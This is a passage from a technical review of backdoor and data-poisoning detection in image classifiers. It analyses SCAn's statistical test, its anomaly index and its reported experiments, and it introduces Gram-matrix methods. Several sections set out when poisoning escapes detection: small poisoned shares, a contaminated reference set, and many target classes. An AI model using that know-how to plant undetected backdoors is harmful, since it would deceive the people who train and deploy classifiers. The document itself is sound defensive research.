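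With more images than features, the inverse can be computed but may still be unreliable. With 1,000 reference images in 43 classes, 957 independent deviations remain after the defender subtracts the class means. If the true variance is 1 in each of 512 directions, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random covariance matrices, predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.07 to 3.0. Taking the inverse gives the direction at 0.07 a weight of about 14 instead of 1, so the distance can depend heavily on sampling noise.

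Wang and Tang saw a similar effect in face recognition. They trained on 990 photographs and compared faces by Mahalanobis distance along the principal components. Accuracy peaked at 84.3 percent with about 150 components and fell as they added more. They explain that the later components contain more noise than signal, and that dividing by their small variances magnifies the noise.

Wang and Tang note that the usual remedy in linear discriminant analysis is to reduce the number of dimensions by principal component analysis first. This discards the directions in which images vary least, but those can be the ones that reveal the poison, as with the two-pixel trigger of Hayase and colleagues. A defender can instead add a small constant to the diagonal of $S_\varepsilon$, which guarantees an inverse and keeps every direction. The constant has to be large enough to suppress the noise, but a larger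 constant also reduces how much a shift in a low-variance direction adds to the distance.

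## Testing whether a class holds one group or two

Once the defender has estimated $S_\varepsilon$ from the reference set, SCAn examines the training data one class at a time. It looks for the best way to split the class into two groups, then measures how much better two identities fit the class than one. Two identities nearly always fit better, even for a clean class, so the defender also needs to know how much improvement to expect when a class is clean. Tang and colleagues judge this by comparing the classes with one another.

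### Finding the two groups

The defender doesn't know which images are planted, so SCAn alternates between guessing the groups and estimating their identities:

1. Assign each image in the class to group 1 or group 2 at random.
2. Estimate the identities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of the two groups. For groups of more than a few images, these are practically the group means.
3. Compute the separating direction $v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$.
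4. Compute $v^\top r$ for each image and compare it with the midpoint between the groups, $t = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}\mu_1 - \mu_2^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}\mu_2)$. Images with $v^\top r > t$ go into group 1 and the rest into group 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the groups stop changing.

Linear discriminant analysis would choose the same direction *v*, which need not point straight from one mean to the other. In the two-feature example, suppose the current means are (6, 5) and (8, 5) and the photograph is at (8, 7). In ordinary distance, the photograph is closer to the second mean, 2 units away compared with 2.83. But *v* is (−1.14, 0.86), and the dot product with *v* is −2.57 for the first mean, −4.86 for the second and −3.14 for the photograph. The photograph's value is on the first mean's side of the midpoint, −3.71, so it goes into group 1. It is also closer to the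 first mean in Mahalanobis distance, 1.07 compared with 1.51.

Tang and colleagues' paper prints the inequality in step 4 backwards. Substituting $\mu_1$ for *r* gives $v^\top\mu_1 - t$, which equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means and is never negative, so the first group must lie above the midpoint. The printed rule would still divide the images into the same two sets, but it would swap their labels every round, so the labels would never settle.

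Comparing an image with the midpoint assigns it to the nearer mean in Mahalanobis distance. Apart from the small correction in step 2, the procedure is therefore k-means with k = 2, as in activation clustering, but with distances based on variation measured outside the class. Like k-means, it can stop at a split that another round wouldn't improve but that isn't the best overall. Tang and colleagues describe only one random start per class. In 512 dimensions, the means of two random halves differ mostly by chance, so the first direction contains little information about the poison.

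### The statistic J

SCAn next compares two hypotheses about the class. The null hypothesis is that all its feature vectors come from one normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $S_\varepsilon$. The alternative is that they come from two, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same covariance. The statistic *J* is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods of the data under the alternative and under the null hypothesis. The covariance is the same throughout, so most terms cancel and only squared Mahalanobis distances remain:

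$$J = \sum_i \left[(r_i-\mu_0)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r_i-\mu_0) - (r_i-\mu_{c_i})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r_i-\mu_{c_i})\right]$$

Here $c_i$ is the group of image *i*, and *J* is how much the total squared distance falls when SCAn measures each image from its group's mean instead of the class mean.

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues reduce this sum to a short formula. Let the groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, with $N = n_1 + n_2$, and let *d* be the Mahalanobis distance between their means. The class mean is the weighted average of the group means, so it lies a distance $(n_2/N)\,d$ from the first and $(n_1/N)\,d$ from the second. Moving the reference point from a group's own mean to the class mean adds the square of that distance for every member, because the members' deviations from their own mean cancel out. Adding up both groups gives

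$$J = n_1\left(\frac{n_2}{N}\right)^2 d^2 + n_2\left(\frac{n_1}{N}\right)^2 d^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}\,d^2$$

Suppose a class has 1,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned, and the means are 3 apart. The correct split then has $J = 900 \times 100 / 1000 \times 9 = 810$. With only 20 poisoned images at the same distance, *J* is about 176. When the poisoned group is small, $n_1/N$ is close to 1, so *J* is roughly the number of poisoned images times $d^2$.

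Ma and colleagues object to this dependence on the number of poisoned images, especially when SCAn screens inputs after deployment. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 triggered inputs before it can reliably detect further ones. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could have passed an authentication system dozens of times by then. The formula also treats the two groups alike, so a high *J* doesn't show which group is poisoned. When screening inputs, Tang and colleagues therefore suspect the group with fewer of the trusted images.

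### What a clean class scores

A score of 176 or 810 means little without the score of a clean class. Take 1,000 images from a single normal distribution and consider only one direction, scaled so that the variance is 1. The procedure will cut this class in half at its mean. The average of the upper half of a normal distribution is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the lower half is as far below it. The halves are therefore 1.60 apart, and

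$$J = \frac{N}{4}\left(2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\right)^2 = \frac{2N}{\pi} \approx 637$$

This clean class scores 637 although it contains only one group. In the class with 20 poisoned images, the correct split scores 176, so the score gives no basis for choosing it over a split that divides the genuine images.

Let *p* be the poisoned share of the class. Then *J* can be written as $N\,p(1-p)\,d^2$, and the correct split scores higher than a cut through clean data only if $p(1-p)\,d^2$ is greater than $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. Neither paper gives this condition, but it follows from their formula. In the attack on GTSRB that added 800 poisoned images to classes of 912 on average, *p* is about 0.47, so the distance *d* has to exceed 1.6. If 3 percent of the class is poisoned, *d* has to exceed 4.7.

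This is only a rough guide, and it is too pessimistic for data measured along one direction. The procedure sorts images by position, regardless of which ones were planted, so it can find a cut that scores higher than the correct split. The table compares the two scores for a class of 1,000 images, again along one direction and with variance 1 in each group.

| Poisoned images | Distance between means | *J* of the correct split | *J* of the best cut |
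|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 637 |
| 20 | 3 | 176 | about 710 |
| 100 | 3 | 810 | about 1,090 |
| 470 | 1.6 | 638 | about 1,080 |

With 100 poisoned images, the class scores well above a clean one, but the split does not isolate the poisoned images well, since about 200 of the roughly 300 images in the smaller group are genuine. With 20 poisoned images, nearly all of them fall in one half with about 450 genuine ones, and the score is only 11 percent higher than a clean class's. A clean class whose images varied 11 percent more than the pooled estimate would score the same.

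The differences in spread were much larger in the earlier example of animals and vehicles. With its pooled estimate, a class of 1,000 clean cats scores about 990 and a class of 1,000 clean trucks scores about 110. Replacing 100 of the trucks with poisoned images 3 units away raises the truck class's score to only about 190.

High dimensions raise the score of a clean class further. If 1,000 images from one normal distribution have 512 features that vary independently, even two random groups have an average *J* of 512, because their means differ slightly by chance in every direction. Searching for a split then raises the score. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the images will have a variance of about 2.9 in some direction, although the true variance is 1 in every direction, and a cut across that direction alone scores about 1,900. The 100 poisoned images in the table raise the variance in their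 own direction only to 1.81, so the procedure can easily split the class along a chance direction and miss them. A greater distance between the means, or many more images per feature, reduces the problem.

### Why Wilks's theorem does not apply

Tang and colleagues base the interpretation of *J* on Wilks's theorem, a 1938 result about comparing two hypotheses when one is a special case of the other. If the narrower hypothesis is true and the sample is large, twice the log-likelihood ratio follows a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as the wider hypothesis has extra free parameters. They write that in their case this number may be as large as tens of thousands. But a second group adds only a mean vector, which has 512 entries in their traffic-sign network, and one number for the group's share of the images. Counting a group label for every image would add another 912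 for an average GTSRB class, which still leaves the total far below tens of thousands.

Comparing one normal distribution with a mixture of two also violates the theorem's regularity conditions. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) traces this finding to work by Scott and Symons and by Wolfe in 1971, half a century before the published version of SCAn. Wolfe gave up the chi-squared approximation based on simulations.

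One condition is that the data determine the parameters. No amount of data from a clean class can do this, because a single normal distribution can be written as a mixture of two in more than one way. *Testing the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Normal Regression Model* (2022) distinguishes two cases, one where the groups have the same parameters and one where a group has a share of zero. The shares can take any value in the first case, and the empty group's mean can take any value in the second.

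Wilks's argument approximates the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the true parameters. The Fisher information matrix gives the curvature of that function, which measures how precisely the data determine each parameter. *Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity* (2018) explains that for a normal mixture this matrix is singular when only one group exists, so the likelihood ratio does not converge to a chi-squared distribution. If two equal groups move slightly apart in opposite directions, the class mean stays the same and the variance grows only with the square of the gap. The first derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is therefore zero, so the curvature disappears in that direction and information about the gap has to come from second derivatives. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression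 Models* (2025) uses those second derivatives to derive the correct distribution for a related economic model.

The theorem does not hold even for a simple mixture in which both distributions are known and only the share of the second is unknown. *Parametric estimation and tests through divergences and duality technique* (2008) gives the limit in this case as an equal mixture of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and a point at zero, rather than the chi-squared distribution alone. In about half of all large clean samples, the best estimate of the second group's share is zero, so the statistic is also zero.

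SCAn avoids a worse problem, an unbounded likelihood, by giving both groups the same fixed covariance. If each group could have its own covariance, one group could shrink onto a single image, and the likelihood would grow without limit. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) reports that the likelihood ratio for normal mixtures with unknown means and variances diverges to infinity unless the analyst imposes suitable constraints. *Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (2019) considers groups with a common covariance, which is close to SCAn's model. The likelihood then stays bounded, but the Fisher information matrix is still singular in one direction.

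*J* is even further from chi-squared than these results imply, because SCAn doesn't compute the likelihood of a mixture. A mixture likelihood allows for an image having come from either group, weighted by the groups' shares, whereas SCAn assigns each image entirely to one group and ignores the shares. With a single feature and a clean class, one would expect *J* to average 1 or 2 under the theorem, but with 1,000 images it actually averages 637. A true mixture likelihood would be only slightly higher than the likelihood of a single normal distribution in that case. With 512 features, *J* would follow a chi-squared distribution with 512 degrees of freedom if the images stayed in their random starting groups, but searching for a better split makes *J* much larger.

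Instead of relying on the theorem, a defender could simulate clean classes by drawing *N* feature vectors from a normal distribution with covariance $S_\varepsilon$, running the same search on them, and repeating this many times to see what scores arise by chance. The simulation would account for the hard assignment, the number of features and the class size. It would still depend on $S_\varepsilon$ being right for every class, so it would not help with the cats and trucks.

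### The anomaly index

Tang and colleagues do not calculate a probability from the chi-squared distribution. They reason that with *k* degrees of freedom, where *k* is large, the rescaled score $(J-k)/\sqrt{2k}$ is approximately standard normal, and then look for outliers among the rescaled scores of all the classes. But subtracting *k* from every score moves the median by the same amount, and dividing by $\sqrt{2k}$ shrinks every deviation in the same proportion. Both changes cancel, which leaves

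$$J^*_t = \frac{|J_t - \operatorname{median}(J)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{MAD}(J)}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation over the classes. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. This is the same kind of index that Neural Cleanse applies to the sizes of its recovered patterns. The wrong number of degrees of freedom therefore has no effect on which classes SCAn flags.

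SCAn flags a class if $J^*$ exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.39, which is 2 on the logarithmic scale that Tang and colleagues plot. They state that this threshold rejects the null hypothesis with a confidence above $1 - 10^{-9}$. If the scores of clean classes were normal with a common mean and spread, the chance of exceeding 7.39 would be even smaller, about $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$. That assumption was supposed to follow from Wilks's theorem and from all classes varying alike. Without it, the only general guarantee is Chebyshev's inequality, under which up to 1.8 percent of values can lie more than 7.39 standard deviations from their mean. Over the 43 classes of GTSRB, that could mean almost one false alarm per model. The true rate is probably much lower, but it has to be measured experimentally.

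Suppose nine clean classes score 590, 605, 615, 625, 635, 645, 660, 675 and 700, and a poisoned class scores 1,000. The median of the ten scores is 640 and the median absolute deviation is 30, so the poisoned class has an index of 360 / (1.4826 × 30) = 8.1, and SCAn flags it. If the poisoned class had scored 710, like the one with 20 poisoned images in the table, its index would have been 1.6, only slightly above the 1.3 of the highest-scoring clean class.

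Ten classes are too few for a stable measure of spread. If the clean classes at 615 and 675 had scored 600 and 690 instead, the median absolute deviation would have been 37.5, and the index of the class at 1,000 would have fallen to 6.5, below the threshold. For normally distributed scores, the scaled median absolute deviation has a typical error of about 37 percent with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 18 percent with the 43 classes of GTSRB, so the same threshold is much less dependable on CIFAR-10.

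The index is useless with two classes. The median lies halfway between the two scores, so both classes deviate from it equally and have an index of 0.67 whatever their scores are. Tang and colleagues compared the raw values of *J* when they tested SCAn on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish.

Tang and colleagues want to find abnormally high scores, but because the formula takes an absolute value, a class with an abnormally low score also gets a high index. A low *J* means that a second identity hardly improves the fit, so a defender can avoid these alarms by ignoring classes whose *J* is below the median.

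### Class size

*J* is a sum over images, so it grows with class size, but the index compares scores between classes without correcting for this. A clean class of 2,000 images cut in one direction scores about 1,270, and a clean class of 500 scores 318. A large clean class can therefore look suspicious, and a small poisoned class can look normal.

Poisoning also enlarges the target class. When an attacker adds 800 images to a GTSRB class of 912, the expected *J* in one direction rises from 581 to 1,090 even if the new images are indistinguishable from genuine members. On ILSVRC2012, which has 1,001 classes averaging 1,280 images each, Tang and colleagues added poisoned images amounting to 2 percent of the training set, or about 25,600 images. The enlarged class would score about 21 times as high as an average class because of its size alone. With *J* as the paper defines it, a high index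 is therefore not necessarily evidence that SCAn has found a second identity.

Dividing *J* by *N* removes this effect, and the score then depends on the poisoned share and the distance between the means. With many features, however, the division gives small clean classes higher scores than large ones. Two random groups have an average *J* of 512 with 512 features, regardless of class size. Dividing by *N* reduces this to 2.6 for a class of 200 images and 0.26 for a class of 2,000. Comparing each class with simulated clean classes of its own size would correct for both effects.

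### When many classes are poisoned

The median represents clean classes only if most classes are clean. Suppose five of ten classes are poisoned and score about 1,000, while the other five score about 630. The median is 815, every class deviates from it by about 185, and every index is about 0.67. The index can also fail when most classes are clean. With six clean classes at 605, 615, 625, 635, 645 and 660 and four poisoned ones at 1,000, the poisoned classes have an index of only 5.5. The median deviation still comes from clean classes, but the poisoned classes increase it and move the median score towards the upper end of the clean scores.

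Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted classes must stay below half of the total, and say that a larger reference set helps up to that limit. They argue that targeting more classes exposes the attacker, because the model becomes visibly less accurate and the triggers work less often. Whether this holds depends on the attack. Ma and colleagues tested sample-specific triggers that make the model label each class as the next one, so that every class is a target, and found that the index fails. For attacks that target fewer classes, they keep the index and its threshold of $e^2$ but replace *J* with a kernel statistic that doesn't assume normal distributions.

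## What the two-group test caught in experiments

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on four image datasets and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. GTSRB and CIFAR-10 are small. ILSVRC2012 has 1.28 million photographs of everyday objects, and MegaFace has 4 million photographs of faces.

The SCAn experiments used five networks on each of GTSRB, ILSVRC2012 and MegaFace, one trained on clean data and four poisoned, each with a different source-specific trigger. Poisoned images made up 2 percent of the training set and cover images 1 percent, and a random 10 percent of the dataset was the reference set. With three of the triggers, the networks misclassified 96 to 99 percent of triggered source images as the target class, and with the fourth, 81 to 84 percent. Their accuracy on ordinary images stayed within half a percentage point of the clean network's. The target class's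 anomaly index was orders of magnitude higher than those of the clean classes. On GTSRB, SCAn also detected the trigger that mixed poisoned and genuine images most thoroughly, a 2 × 2 pixel box in the centre of the picture.

The size of the gap means less on the two large datasets. An average person in MegaFace has six photographs, while 2 percent of the training set is about 80,000 images. If all of these went into one class, that class was almost entirely poison. The index does not correct for class size, so by the earlier calculation for a single direction, even a clean class of 80,000 images would score about 13,000 times as high as an average MegaFace class. An average source class also could not have supplied that many different pictures, and Tang and colleagues do not explain where they got them.

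GTSRB is a better test because its classes already vary in size, as *Co-domain Embedding using Deep Quadruplet Networks for Unseen Traffic Sign Recognition* (2017) notes. A small class with 800 extra images can still be smaller than some clean classes, so size alone would not reliably identify it.

### Comparison with other detectors

For a larger comparison, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with source-specific triggers on GTSRB and 320 on CIFAR-10, then the same numbers with universal triggers. SCAn used 1,000 images from the test set as its reference set. The table gives each detector's false-positive rate when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the target classes or triggered inputs.

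| Detector | GTSRB, universal | GTSRB, source-specific | CIFAR-10, universal | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flagging classes* | | | | |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| *Flagging single inputs* | | | | |
| SCAn | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
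| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |

Each GTSRB network has 42 normal classes, for a total of 57,792 across all the networks. With a false-positive rate of 0.15 percent, the two-group test produced about 87 false alarms and correctly flagged 1,307 target classes, a precision of 94 percent. Activation clustering would flag about 33 of the 42 normal classes in every network. Neural Cleanse did no better than ranking classes at random, which would also flag 95 percent of normal classes to catch 95 percent of targets.

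With universal triggers, the three class detectors' results were closer. Neural Cleanse's false-positive rate of 9.4 percent means about four false alarms per GTSRB network, although Tang and colleagues call all three detectors' false-positive rates negligible.

SCAn's advantage over activation clustering grew when the methods had to catch more of the target classes. To catch 99.5 percent of the source-specific targets on GTSRB, SCAn's false-positive rate rose only to 0.19 percent, while activation clustering's rose to 90.6 percent. SCAn must therefore have scored nearly all the target classes well above the normal ones. On CIFAR-10, SCAn still had no false positives, while activation clustering had a false-positive rate of 47.8 percent.

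These rates measure how well each score ranks poisoned classes above clean ones. A defender could not set the threshold that catches 95 percent of targets, because finding it requires knowing which classes are targets. At its own threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged only 6.5 percent of targets and 5.4 percent of normal classes, very different from the figures in the table. Tang and colleagues give no corresponding rates for SCAn's threshold of 7.39.

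The experiments also covered ABS, a 2019 detector that looks for individual units that respond much more strongly when a trigger is present. On 320 poisoned and 320 clean CIFAR-10 networks, catching 95 percent of those with source-specific triggers meant also flagging 64.3 percent of the clean ones. Two methods that repair a network instead of detecting the poison did little against these triggers. One reduced the attack success rate from 76 to 74 percent, and the other from 98 to 92 percent.

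*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that newer detectors are still consistently less accurate against attacks with one or several source classes than against attacks that use all classes, at similar poisoning rates.

### How much of the target class was poisoned

The 800 poisoned images in the source-specific attacks on GTSRB made up 2 percent of the training set but 47 percent of an average target class. For a given distance between the groups, the correct split improves the fit most when the groups are equal in size, so these attacks were close to the easiest case for SCAn. The same 800 images would make up 73 percent of a class that started with 300 images and 29 percent of one that started with 2,000.

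Some detectors can miss a half-poisoned class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested clustering on a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 genuine and 5,000 poisoned images. Clustering flagged nothing in any of five runs, probably because a built-in rule ignores a suspicious group if it makes up too large a share of its class. On chest X-rays, where 28 percent of the target class was poisoned, the same method flagged at least 466 of 471 poisoned images in every run, with no false positives.

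SCAn's own CIFAR-10 results are for a less favourable share of poisoned images, 17 percent of the target class. Tang and colleagues added 1,000 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. They also added 1,500 cover images from three other classes. By the rough rule derived earlier, the correct split then scores higher than a cut through clean data if the group means are at least 2.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.6 on GTSRB. But every clean CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so the target class also stood out by its size. The paper does not include a clean class of 6,000 images, which would be a useful control.

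Real attacks can poison a smaller share of the target class. Tran and colleagues used 250 poisoned images in some of their CIFAR-10 attacks, which was under 5 percent of the class. At that share, the same rule would require a distance of about 3.7. Tang and colleagues do not compare SCAn's detection rates at different poisoned shares, so their results do not show at what share the test begins to fail.

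### Screening inputs after deployment

To screen inputs one at a time, SCAn starts with the clean reference images of each class. It adds each new input's feature vector to the class that the network assigned, splits that class again and recomputes the index. It flags the input if the index exceeds the threshold and the input is in the group with fewer reference images. A single triggered input cannot form a second group, so Tang and colleagues estimate that about 50 must accumulate before detection is reliable.

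The experiment used 4,000 images, half of them triggered. In a random order, roughly the first 100 images would include 50 triggered ones. If only one input in 1,000 carried the trigger, it would take about 50,000 inputs to see that many.

The paper also reports results at a true-positive rate of 99.5 percent, where SCAn flagged 1.8 percent of clean inputs on GTSRB under source-specific triggers, compared with 0.32 percent in the table. That rate allows only ten misses among 2,000 triggered images, so either SCAn's threshold was low enough to catch most of the first 50, or the count leaves them out. Tang and colleagues attribute SCAn's slightly higher error rate under universal triggers to its dependence on accumulated images.

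When attacks are rare, even a false positive rate of 0.32 percent can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of 100,000 inputs contained the trigger, SCAn would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 320 others, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

### How large and how clean the reference set must be

Using source-specific triggers and the same 2 percent of poison, Tang and colleagues reduced the reference set to 0.3 percent of the dataset, and SCAn still distinguished the target class. They report averages over five runs, which can hide an occasional miss. On GTSRB, 0.3 percent is 118 images, fewer than three per class. Within classes, these images vary in only about 75 of the 512 feature directions, so $S_\varepsilon$ has no inverse without a correction, and the paper does not describe one.

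The researchers also tested SCAn with a partly poisoned reference set. They replaced between 1 and 25 percent of the reference images in each class with poisoned ones, and SCAn remained effective up to 17 percent.

This tolerance probably depends on how much of the target class is poisoned. In the worst case, the poisoned reference images are shifted by *d* standard deviations in the same direction in every class. If they make up a share *q* of the reference set, they raise the estimated variance in that direction from 1 to $1 + q(1-q)d^2$, and the distance SCAn measures between the groups becomes

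$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+q(1-q)d^2}} < \frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

When 17 percent of the reference set is contaminated, the measured distance between the groups cannot exceed 2.7, however far apart they really are. That is enough to detect a class that is nearly half poison, which requires a distance of about 1.6. Detecting a class with 3 percent poison requires about 4.7, so a contaminated reference set could hide it completely.

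Other defences can be much less tolerant. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put poisoned images into the trusted sets of five methods other than SCAn. With one poisoned image among 100, a frequency-based detector found 3.1 percent of poisoned samples, down from 99.95 percent. With eight among 1,000, the attack success rate after repair with I-BAU rose from 12.6 to 81.8 percent. But MW-Net, a training method designed to handle wrong labels, lost only about 9 points of accuracy with 20 mislabelled images among 100. The abstract's claim that less than 1 percent of poison greatly weakens all five methods is therefore too broad.

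SCAn uses the reference set only to estimate average patterns of variation, which may explain why one bad image affects it less than it affects the frequency detector. A defender would still want to check the reference images, but looking at them helps only with some attacks. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at noticing wrong labels, though they missed some. When the attacker altered images slightly and kept their correct labels, people did little better than random selection.

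### Blended triggers, poison frogs and attempts at evasion

A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly instead of replacing a small part of it. Tang and colleagues mixed a Hello Kitty picture into training images at 20 percent strength, and SCAn again detected the target class. They present the result as a plot, without error rates.

They also tested SCAn on poison frogs, an attack that uses images that look like one class to a person but have features close to those of another. They made 70 such images from photographs of dogs, gave them features resembling those of fish, and added them to the dog class. The dog class then contained one group with dog features and another with fish features, the kind of mixture SCAn looks for. The dog class's raw *J* was far higher than the fish class's.

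Seventy images is far fewer than in the other tests, but the evidence is a single comparison between two classes. Dog photographs may vary more than fish photographs even without poison. Comparing the dog class's scores before and after the attack would be a better check.

Two attempts to defeat SCAn failed. In the first, Tang and colleagues trained 100 other networks to see whether an attacker could estimate the covariance matrix that SCAn uses. The typical error was as large as the matrix. In the second, they ran an automated search for a trigger with a low anomaly index on GTSRB. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on a machine with two graphics processors, the index had not fallen meaningfully. The trigger had hardly changed either, so the attempt may have failed as much because the search was weak as because SCAn is hard to evade.

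### Many target classes

An attacker can also use several triggers, each with its own target class. With a reference set of 1 percent of GTSRB, SCAn began to miss some target classes at eight triggers. It could handle more with a larger reference set, up to 21 of the 43 classes when the set was 18 percent of the dataset. The defender would then have to verify about 7,060 images, or 164 per class, which is a lot of work.

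The anomaly index itself makes this case difficult. With 22 clean classes and 21 poisoned ones scoring well above them, the median is the highest clean score, and the median absolute deviation is the full range of the clean scores. To exceed the threshold of 7.39, a poisoned class must score about 11 times that range above the highest clean class. A better estimate of $S_\varepsilon$ can help by bringing the clean scores closer together and raising the poisoned ones, as long as most classes are clean.

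Tang and colleagues argue that such an attack is noticeable. They base this on a test on ILSVRC2012 with more than half of the classes as targets, in which the network's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 71.1 percent and the attack success rate fell from 99.3 to 58.4 percent.

Other attacks can reduce accuracy much less. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) poisoned all ten CIFAR-10 classes by adding images of unrelated objects, with a different kind of object for each target class. The networks averaged 93 percent accuracy and an attack success rate of 86 percent, compared with 94 and 90 percent in the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiments. A one-point drop in accuracy would give a defender little warning, and the attack undermined SODA, another detector that looks for outlying classes.

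### Classes that are naturally mixed

SCAn tests whether a class contains two groups, which can happen even when nobody has poisoned the class. For example, some high-scoring MegaFace classes contained both baby and adult photographs of one person. Tang and colleagues suggest using such scores to find difficult examples for evaluating a classifier.

These classes still scored well below the poisoned ones, but that is only weakly reassuring, because the poisoned classes may have contained tens of thousands of images. In a smaller attack, the scores would be closer. A class with three baby photographs and three adult ones has $J = 1.5\,d^2$, where *d* is the distance between the groups, and so does a class with three genuine photographs and three poisoned ones. SCAn can distinguish them only if *d* is larger for the poisoned class, so a defender has to look at the images before deciding that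 a flagged class is poisoned.

One experiment gives some reason to expect natural subgroups to be closer together. Chen and colleagues merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Activation clustering separated the poisoned digits from the genuine ones with 99.9 percent accuracy and did not divide the genuine digits by shape. This fits their explanation that a network does not need to learn the differences within a class. A face classifier also does not need to separate baby photographs from adult ones of the same person, but the higher scores on MegaFace suggest that some of the difference remains.

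It was harder to decide whether a varied class was poisoned. The merged digit class had a silhouette score of 0.15 with poison and 0.11 without it. A class of many different warning signs scored 0.09 both without poison and with 30 percent of its images poisoned, even though clustering had separated the poisoned images perfectly.

SCAn avoids some false alarms by comparing classes with one another. The GTSRB training images come in tracks of 30 consecutive frames, so an average clean class has about 30 series of very similar pictures. This may raise every class's score, but it does not by itself make any class an outlier. A false alarm is more likely when one class has subgroups and most others do not, as in MegaFace, where the photographs of a few people span childhood and adulthood.

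The false-positive rates in the comparison table come from poisoned networks, so they do not show how often SCAn flags a class when all the data are clean. Some later work reports this. The detector in *SCR* flagged no class on three unpoisoned datasets. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* found that clustering flagged no clean chest X-rays in five runs, but on clean CIFAR-10 it produced false positives that depended on the random seed, and the paper could not explain why. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US research programme that partly funded SCAn, suggests that clean networks can learn accidental correlations from biased samples, and that detectors may mistake these for backdoors.

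## Gram matrices and higher-order feature statistics

SCAn can detect a poisoned group only through its mean, but two groups with the same mean can still differ in how their features vary together. In the two-feature class of speed-limit signs, the covariance between digits and board was 3. Suppose the planted images have the same mean, (6, 5), and the same variances, but a covariance of −3, so that strong digits go with a faint board. Neither feature looks unusual on its own, but the product of the two averages 33 for the genuine signs and 27 for the planted ones. Beatrix looks for unusual products of this kind.

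### The Gram matrix of one image

A convolutional layer applies a set of filters at many positions in an image, and the readings of one filter over all positions make up a channel. With *n* channels and *m* positions, the readings form a table *v* with *n* rows and *m* columns. The Gram matrix of the image at that layer is

$$G = vv^\top, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{ik}\,v_{jk}$$

Each entry of the Gram matrix is the product of two channels' activations, summed over all positions, so it is large when both channels are strong in the same places. Each diagonal entry pairs a channel with itself.

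Suppose two images each have two channels and two positions. Channel one has the values (1, 3) in both images. Channel two has the values (1, 3) in the first image and (3, 1) in the second. The diagonal entries of both Gram matrices are all 10, but the off-diagonal entry is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 for the first image and 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 for the second.

Many networks average each channel over all positions just before the output layer. In this example the averages are (2, 2) for both images, so such a network must give them the same label, and a detector that uses only the averages can't distinguish them. The Gram matrices computed before averaging differ, which shows that the network reached the same feature vector in two different ways.

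### From textures to unfamiliar images

The use of Gram matrices of network features comes from research on texture. The vision scientist Béla Julesz conjectured that joint statistics of the pixels describe a texture completely, and later models used hand-picked statistics of filter responses. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced these with the Gram matrices of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of a source image. The resulting images were almost indistinguishable from many natural textures, although the method sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls. When the source was an ordinary photograph, the new image kept the local detail but scrambled the layout, because a Gram matrix sums over positions and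 so does not record where anything was.

The Gram matrix contains most of the information about what is in a picture. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the Gram matrices of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct object was among its top five predictions 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent for the full network. A detector therefore has to compare an image with clean images of the same class, or ordinary differences between stop signs and speed-limit signs could hide the effect of a trigger.

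In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge used the same matrices to represent artistic style. They generated images that matched the features of a photograph of Tübingen and the Gram matrices of a painting, such as *The Starry Night*. More recently, *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) generated its textures by matching Gram matrices.

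*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) explains style transfer statistically. It treats the readings at each position as one sample, so a layer with 14 × 14 positions provides 196 samples from a single image. Matching two Gram matrices then amounts to minimising the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of samples differ, with a kernel that squares the dot product of two samples. Beatrix uses the same measure with a different kernel when it judges whole classes. Li and colleagues also got comparable pictures by matching only the channel averages, so products of channels are not essential for representing style.

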